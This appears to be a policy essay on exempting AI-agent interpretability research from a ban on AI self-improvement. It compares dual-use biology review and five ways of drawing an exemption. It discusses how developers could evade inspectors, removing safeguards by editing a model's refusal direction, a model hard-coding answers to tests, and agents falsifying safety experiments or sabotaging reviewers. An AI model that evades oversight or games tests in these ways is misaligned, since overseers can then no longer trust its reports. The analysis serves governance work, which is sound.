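A list for interpretability would need to include effects that make AI progress faster or cheaper, as well as effects that enable misuse. The table is one possible draft, and its right-hand column gives earlier results that would have qualified. People did most of that work, so a ban on AI improving AI would not have applied, but the examples show the kind of finding the list would cover.

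| Effect of concern | Nearest effect in biology | Earlier result that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Raises general capability at fixed training compute | Makes an agent more harmful | Gated attention, with about two more points on MMLU |
| Cuts the cost of training a model of a given capability | Helps an agent spread | Matching a full dataset with a selected 5% of it |
| Cuts the cost of running a model of a given capability | Helps an agent spread | StreamingLLM and DuoAttention |
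| Gives a model a skill that only another model had | Changes which species an agent infects | Steering base models into solving more maths problems |
| Cuts the time or labour needed to develop the next model | None | Training data that Claude Sonnet 5 chose for an early Opus 4.8 |
| Removes a safeguard or helps a model evade a detector | Undermines a vaccine or evades detection | Editing the direction that makes a model refuse requests |

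Biology's rules best fit the last effect, which concerns misuse, while the first five concern progress. Two biological effects, making a population more susceptible and re-creating an extinct agent, have no obvious counterpart in AI research.

The list would also need a minimum effect size, because almost any fact about a model could save somebody a little compute. Suppose the threshold is 5% and, as in the 2026 policy, research needs review only if experts expect the effect with non-trivial likelihood. An agent that labels a dictionary of features would then need no review, but one that counts the readable neurons in two architectures to find out which trains better would, although neither project changes a model.

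### One finding from start to finish

Suppose an AI agent at a company, rather than Tigges and colleagues, had discovered that a model can do without most of its neuron activations on any one token, and the company had to follow the biologists' procedure.

At the start, a researcher asks the agent which neurons matter for each token and confirms in writing that she expects none of the listed effects. Overnight, the agent reports that the model can do without about 82% of the activations with only a small rise in prediction error. She now has to decide whether this finding could make the model at least 5% cheaper to run.

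A rough calculation helps. Each neuron needs three pieces of arithmetic of about equal size: its two weighted sums and the addition of its output to the residual stream. The model has to do the first two before anyone knows that an activation is weak, so only the third can be skipped. If neurons take half of the model's compute, then

saving = 1/2 × 1/3 × 82% ≈ 14%

If there were a way to predict the weak activations perfectly in advance without using any compute, the model could skip all three pieces and save 1/2 × 82% = 41%. Both figures are upper limits, because chips handle regular blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. The model also gets slightly worse. Still, 14% is well above the threshold, so she stops the agent and reports the result.

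The committee has to weigh the benefit for safety against the risk of making models cheaper to run. The benefit is that auditors could concentrate on far fewer neurons for each token. One member might consider the risk small because engineers already had the idea. A 2023 system called Deja Vu tried to predict which neurons each token would need. Another member might reply that the agent has shown how much there is to gain in a modern model, which gives engineers a reason to try. The first view would clear the project, while the second could put it in the prohibited group. At a company, all five members might also own shares whose value depends on cheaper models, although the policy requires members without such conflicts.

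If they decide that the finding has only the potential for a listed effect, the mitigation plan could allow the agent to label the remaining neurons but forbid it to write faster code, measure running times or train a predictor. The plan could also keep the agent's code away from the engineers who run the company's products. There is no funder to agree to these terms, so a regulator has to. If the outside review takes the full 90 days, then at the pace of Claude Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8, an agent could try about 1,800 solutions while the company waits.

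At the publication stage, the committee could hold back the agent's code or the list of important neurons. That would achieve little, because the useful finding, that most activations can be dropped, fits in one sentence. By contrast, an editor could remove the specific genetic changes from the H5N1 papers and still leave meaningful papers.

The procedure stops the agent from turning its own discovery into faster code and leaves a record a regulator can inspect. But unless the plan also keeps that single sentence from the company's human engineers, one of them can read it and start work on a predictor the same day.

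### Where the template fails

Biology's older rules were workable largely because of the list of agents. Suppose one biology project in 100 involves a listed agent, and one in 20 might have a listed effect, whatever the agent. Out of 10,000 projects, 500 might have a listed effect, but only about five would also involve a listed agent. Interpretability has no comparable list, so a committee would have to review all 500.

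A regulator could list models instead, for example every model above a certain size. However, important findings about large models can come from smaller ones, as with attention sinks. The 2026 policy shows that rules can work without a list, at least on paper, and Wain-Hobson welcomes the change because no list can cover everything that research might produce. But without a list, institutions must evaluate all their life sciences research, including work that nobody considers dangerous.

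Biology's rules also depend on a physical step between an idea and a danger. The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Review begins when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an organism, which leaves time to review a design before anybody builds it. In AI, an agent that finds a better design can often test it immediately on the same computers. Interpretability is entirely computational, so copying biology's boundary literally would exempt all of it.

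Review committees also can't keep up with AI agents. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) says existing ethics boards may have to handle far more proposals as AI systems write them, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that human review may become perfunctory. If a company ran 10,000 agent projects a month and a regulator spent one hour auditing each of a quarter of them, the audits would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 16 full-time staff. An hour may be too little to judge whether a circuit could inspire a better architecture. AI reviewers could do more, but somebody would have to check them too, as with MechEvalAgent.

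Biologists can judge each project separately because the harm they worry about is one person misusing one result, but faster AI progress comes from many small gains. Fifty findings that each make a model 1% more efficient would together make it about 64% more efficient, since 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64. A committee that reviewed each finding separately against a 5% threshold would approve all fifty. A researcher might also divide a larger finding into several small projects to stay below the threshold.

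The biology rules' dependence on public money is the easiest problem to fix. Universities follow the rules because they could lose their grants, and private AI companies have no such grants. But a ban on AI improving AI would presumably be a law that applied to private companies, and they would need the exemption to use AI systems for interpretability. The regulator could therefore withdraw the exemption from a company that hid a finding, much as an agency can withdraw a university's funding.

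## Which line could an exemption draw?

A regulator can withdraw an exemption fairly only if everyone can tell which work it covers. A law could define that work in at least five ways:

- by stated purpose, so that the exemption covers whatever a developer does for the sake of safety
- by activity, so that it covers work that describes a model but not work that changes one
- by destination, so that it covers any study, but the findings may not enter the training of a more capable model
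- by measured effect, so that it covers work that doesn't raise a model's general capability
- by case review, so that a committee judges each project, as in dual-use biology

### What current drafts forbid

The most detailed draft is a treaty text from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This includes research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, if they would significantly increase capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute needed. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if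 it doesn't advance general abilities. The article doesn't mention interpretability. It probably wouldn't restrict labelling neurons, but it would restrict discovering a training method that needs much less compute, whatever the laboratory called the project. The draft therefore restricts research by its expected effect, then has an international body decide case by case what to prohibit and what to allow under monitoring.

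Bills in the US Congress mostly define what they ban by what an AI system can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, doesn't mention interpretability. In it, Casar says the bill would also halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison and is unlikely to pass.

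Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act focuses on collecting information. It would let federal evaluators request developers' own figures on AI-driven development, including how much of the work no person reviews, according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

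A ban on certain systems leaves little room to exempt certain research, because an agent that can propose a hypothesis about a circuit, write code to test it and revise its explanation can probably test a new architecture too. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers limiting code to 5% of a model's training data so that the model can't automate AI research. A model trained that way would probably also be bad at interpretability research. An exemption makes more sense under a rule that forbids a kind of work, as the improvement ban does.

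### Six cases

To compare the five lines, suppose a company has a model that tells journalists the Colosseum is in Milan, and that an AI agent does one of the following:

1. Labelling neurons: the agent writes a description of every neuron.
2. Finding a circuit: it ablates components to learn how the model recognises a journalist.
3. Auditing before release: it questions the model and discovers the false answers.
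4. Steering a deployed model: it finds the direction behind the false answers, and the company subtracts that direction whenever the model runs.
5. Using a probe as a reward: it builds a probe for false claims, and the company rewards the model in training for low readings.
6. Retraining on audit findings: it writes training examples in which journalists get the right city.

A good exemption would permit labelling, circuit finding and auditing, because they inform people about a model without improving it. It would also permit steering, which seldom raises general ability. It would bar developers from using a probe as a reward, since they can use the same method to shorten a model's reasoning and the training may make the probe useless as a detector. It would allow retraining to repair the audited model but not to build a stronger successor.

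The last two judgements are debatable. Someone who thinks truthful models are worth some extra capability would allow probe rewards, which would give the purpose and measured-effect lines fewer wrong results in the table.

| Case | Desired result | Purpose | Activity | Destination | Measured effect | Case review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling neurons | Permit | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
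| Finding a circuit | Permit | Permits | Wrongly stops | Permits | Permits | Permits, after a delay |
| Auditing before release | Permit | Permits | Permits, without steering or ablation | Permits | Permits | Permits, after a delay |
| Steering a deployed model | Permit | Permits | Wrongly stops | Permits | Permits | Depends on the committee |
| Using a probe as a reward | Stop | Wrongly permits | Stops | Stops | Wrongly permits | Depends on the committee |
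| Retraining on audit findings | Permit repairs, stop successors | Permits both | Stops both | Stops both | Permits both | Depends on the committee |

The destination column uses a strict reading of "more capable", under which a model that answers more questions correctly has become more capable.

### Stated purpose

All six cases have a plausible safety purpose, so the purpose line permits all of them. Its main attraction is that it allows almost all safety work, but it also allows almost everything else.

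An inspector has an advantage when the researcher is an AI agent, because the company has to write down the agent's instructions. The inspector could compare those instructions and the agent's transcripts with the purpose stated on the application. Knowing who receives the results would also help, since a report on idle components that goes straight to the team designing the next model suggests a second purpose.

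However, a developer can often relabel capability work without lying. If an agent compares two architectures by counting their readable neurons, the developer could truthfully describe this in its application as research into which designs people can understand, even if it uses the count to choose its next model. One of the checks Scher lists is to have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. All of them could sign honestly in this case, and Scher thinks the check would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

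### Activity

Compliance is easier to check if a rule exempts only description. An inspector can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if any weight changes, before and after a project. But checksums don't detect steering, which changes a model's behavior without changing its weights, so the inspector would also need to see the software that runs the model. Compute logs wouldn't help much, because a model with one component ablated uses the chips in nearly the same way as an intact one.

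The line wrongly stops circuit finding, which depends on ablation. Allowing temporary changes in experiments would fix this, but it would also permit steering experiments that raise mathematics scores. Without this allowance, the losses include tested circuits, steering as a quick fix for a deployed model, and any repair an AI system designs.

In the table, the activity line stops the use of a probe as a reward, but a developer could avoid this by dividing the work. An agent could build the probe, which only reads activations, and a human engineer could write the code that connects it to training. The agent would stay within the exemption, and the ban doesn't apply to the engineer. The only clue in the agent's transcripts would be unusual care about whether the probe gives a smooth score that training can use.

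### Measured effect

To apply the measured-effect line, an inspector would need a set of tests and access to the model before and after the work. This line catches one case that the purpose and destination lines miss. If an agent steered a base model into solving many more mathematics problems, as Venhoff and colleagues did by hand, the test scores would rise and the exemption would end.

The line wrongly permits training with probe rewards, because Gemma's benchmark scores barely changed after this training even though the model gave fewer false answers. It also permits using audit findings to train a successor, because benchmarks don't measure the weeks of work that the findings saved.

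The same line puts safety work that makes models more reliable most at risk, because this work can also raise benchmark scores. Suppose a coding model solves 60% of a set of problems honestly and fakes another 10% by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests. Retraining stops the faking, and the model now solves 66% honestly. Its score on a benchmark with hidden tests rises by six points, so the company loses its exemption. Reducing false answers could likewise raise a model's score on a test of factual knowledge and end the exemption.

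Relabelling is easy if the company has a say in the tests. It could choose an exam on which the model already scores 97%, so the score can rise by at most three points however much the model improves at other things. It could also limit how long the model may reason during the test and remove the limit afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem in its comments on a proposed federal framework. It noted that recursive self-improvement has no agreed evaluation method, and that under the framework a federal centre would develop one later with the companies being evaluated.

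Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the interviews suggest that a better benchmark wouldn't fully solve this. One participant said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain in capability as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. Using the tests to prompt investigations seems better than using them to decide who is exempt.

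### Case review

A committee could reach the desired result in all six cases or in none, and it would need the most evidence, including research plans, agent transcripts and drafts of publications. Scher suggests that automated screening could make registering plans much faster than it is in medical research. Registration would also make violations harder to excuse, because if a laboratory did forbidden work, either the reviewers had misclassified its plan or the laboratory had evaded the process. But Scher accepts that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

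Agents make registration less informative because they change direction in response to results. A company's plan to label neurons could be accurate when filed but out of date within hours, if the agent starts comparing how quickly two versions of the model run. A developer who wanted to pass off capability work as safety research could file a broad plan and rely on the agent to find something useful. To detect this, an inspector would need the whole transcript, and an AI reviewer would probably have to read it first. Scher warns that such a reviewer must be hard to trick and must not be trying to sabotage the process.

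The main loss would be speed. If a company needs a committee's approval to audit a new model, it has to delay the release or cut back the audit. A regulator could avoid this by approving routine work, such as labelling and standard audits, in advance. The committee would then spend its time on unusual projects, which include many of the most useful ones for safety.

### Destination

The destination line matches the desired results best. It depends only on what enters training, not on what researchers do to a model in an experiment, so agents can ablate and steer as much as they need to test an explanation. However, it would still allow steering a base model into better reasoning, because that involves no training.

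A finding can enter training as data, as a reward or as an idea, and an inspector's chances of detecting it differ for each. If it enters as data, the inspector needs a record of where the training examples came from. Scher suggests limiting which models may generate training data, although methods for proving what data a developer used need more research. If it enters as a reward, the inspector needs the training code. The MIRI draft allows training runs above a certain size to use only techniques on an approved list, and a regulator could leave probe rewards off that list.

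Ideas are much harder to track. Compute logs would miss many of them, because small experiments are often enough to develop one. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored. Testing an idea at full scale takes more compute, so an inspector is more likely to notice it at that stage. Scher also proposes auditors who work full time inside the laboratories, like the resident inspectors American nuclear plants have had since 1978. An auditor could notice that the interpretability and training teams meet weekly, but could hardly tell which ideas from those meetings changed the next model.

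Publishing a finding is the easiest way around the destination line. If the rule doesn't cover published findings, a company can post the finding online and let its training team read it. If it does, every developer would need to know which papers relied on an AI interpreter. A ban on publication would be legally difficult in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the classification of AI research a "classic prior restraint", a government order that blocks speech in advance. They see a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default. But the constitutional question remains open, as Scher and colleagues explain. In 1979 the government sued to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

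This line would harm audits most. The agent could legally discover that the model sends journalists to Milan, but the company could not train the model to say Rome, because the repaired model would answer more questions correctly. The company could still cancel the release, filter the answers, add an instruction to the prompt or steer the model. These remedies leave the fault in the weights, so anyone who obtains a copy without the filter gets it too. The company could also retrain on the findings of human auditors, since the line covers only what AI systems discover. That would give it a reason to use AI auditors less, although they can search far more conversations than people can.

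### Can a repair be kept apart from a successor?

The destination line would work much better if it allowed retraining that only makes a model safer. A regulator could try to identify such retraining by its compute, its starting point, its effect on capability or its content.

Compute is a poor guide because a repair can be very cheap. Claude Sonnet 5's best solution for an early Claude Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, so suppose it has a trillion parameters and each example has 2,000 tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so ten passes through the examples take

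6 × 10¹² × (2,400 × 2,000) × 10 ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ operations

The MIRI draft starts monitoring at 10²² operations, about 35 times what a single attempt of this size would take. The search for the solution took more computation than one attempt. Fifty such attempts would take about 1.4 × 10²² operations, just above the threshold, but they would trigger monitoring only if inspectors counted them as one run. A threshold low enough to catch each attempt would also catch harmless repairs of the same size.

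The starting point of training is a more promising place to draw the line. A repair could mean training that starts from a released model and produces its replacement, while training a new model from scratch would count as building a successor. The MIRI draft similarly treats all further training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training, with a limit of 10²³ operations. But a company can build a stronger model by continuing to train an old one, and it could call each stage a repair. The early Opus 4.8 shows how unclear the distinction can be. It was unreleased and most of its alignment training was still to come, so repairing its faults was the same as finishing the product.

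To keep many small repairs from adding up to a large gain, a regulator could add a capability test with a fixed baseline. Suppose the rule allows a gain of one point per repair, and the company makes a repair every month. If the inspector compares each version with the one before, the model could gain 12 points in a year without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original release would keep the total gain within one point, provided that the test is large enough to detect a one-point gain.

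An inspector could also read the training examples. At two minutes each, 2,400 examples would take 80 hours, or two weeks of work for one person. Reading them would show whether they concern the fault in the audit or teach something else, such as harder mathematics. This check would work best for faults that have little to do with general ability, such as flattery or bias. Examples that teach a coding model not to hard-code answers also teach it to write real solutions, so the repair can't be separated from the gain in ability.

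The Sanders–Casar bill would have a new federal department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to the press release in the Orlando Advocate. Removing a capability is probably the easiest kind of retraining to distinguish from building a successor, because it is meant to make the model less capable. Correcting false answers about the Colosseum is harder to classify, since it is meant to improve the model, even if only slightly.

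A human check before training could handle some of these cases. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, discuss a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI system may improve itself or other AI systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". Under this rule, an agent could propose a repair, but a person would have to approve it. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear. They recommend that developers fully understand how they train and test their models, and not rely on AI systems to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. They warn that agents could falsify safety experiments. A person who reads the 2,400 examples would see what the model is about to learn, but not whether the audit that led to them was honest.

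Even a repair confined to one model produces a method that can be reused. Once the company knows which examples stop the false answers, it can use them on its next model and finish that model sooner. A strict rule would forbid this reuse, so human researchers would have to solve the same problem again for each new model. After the Mythos 5 incidents, for example, Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. If an AI system had produced that finding, the strict rule would forbid using it in any stronger model, where it would matter most.

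Whether the ban on reuse makes people safer depends on what happens when a successor fails its audit. If a regulator can block the release, as Amodei has proposed, the company has to wait while its human researchers repair the model, and the ban slows development without lowering the standard for release. If the company can release the model anyway, competition will push it to do so, and the public will get a more capable model with a fault its developer already knew how to remove.
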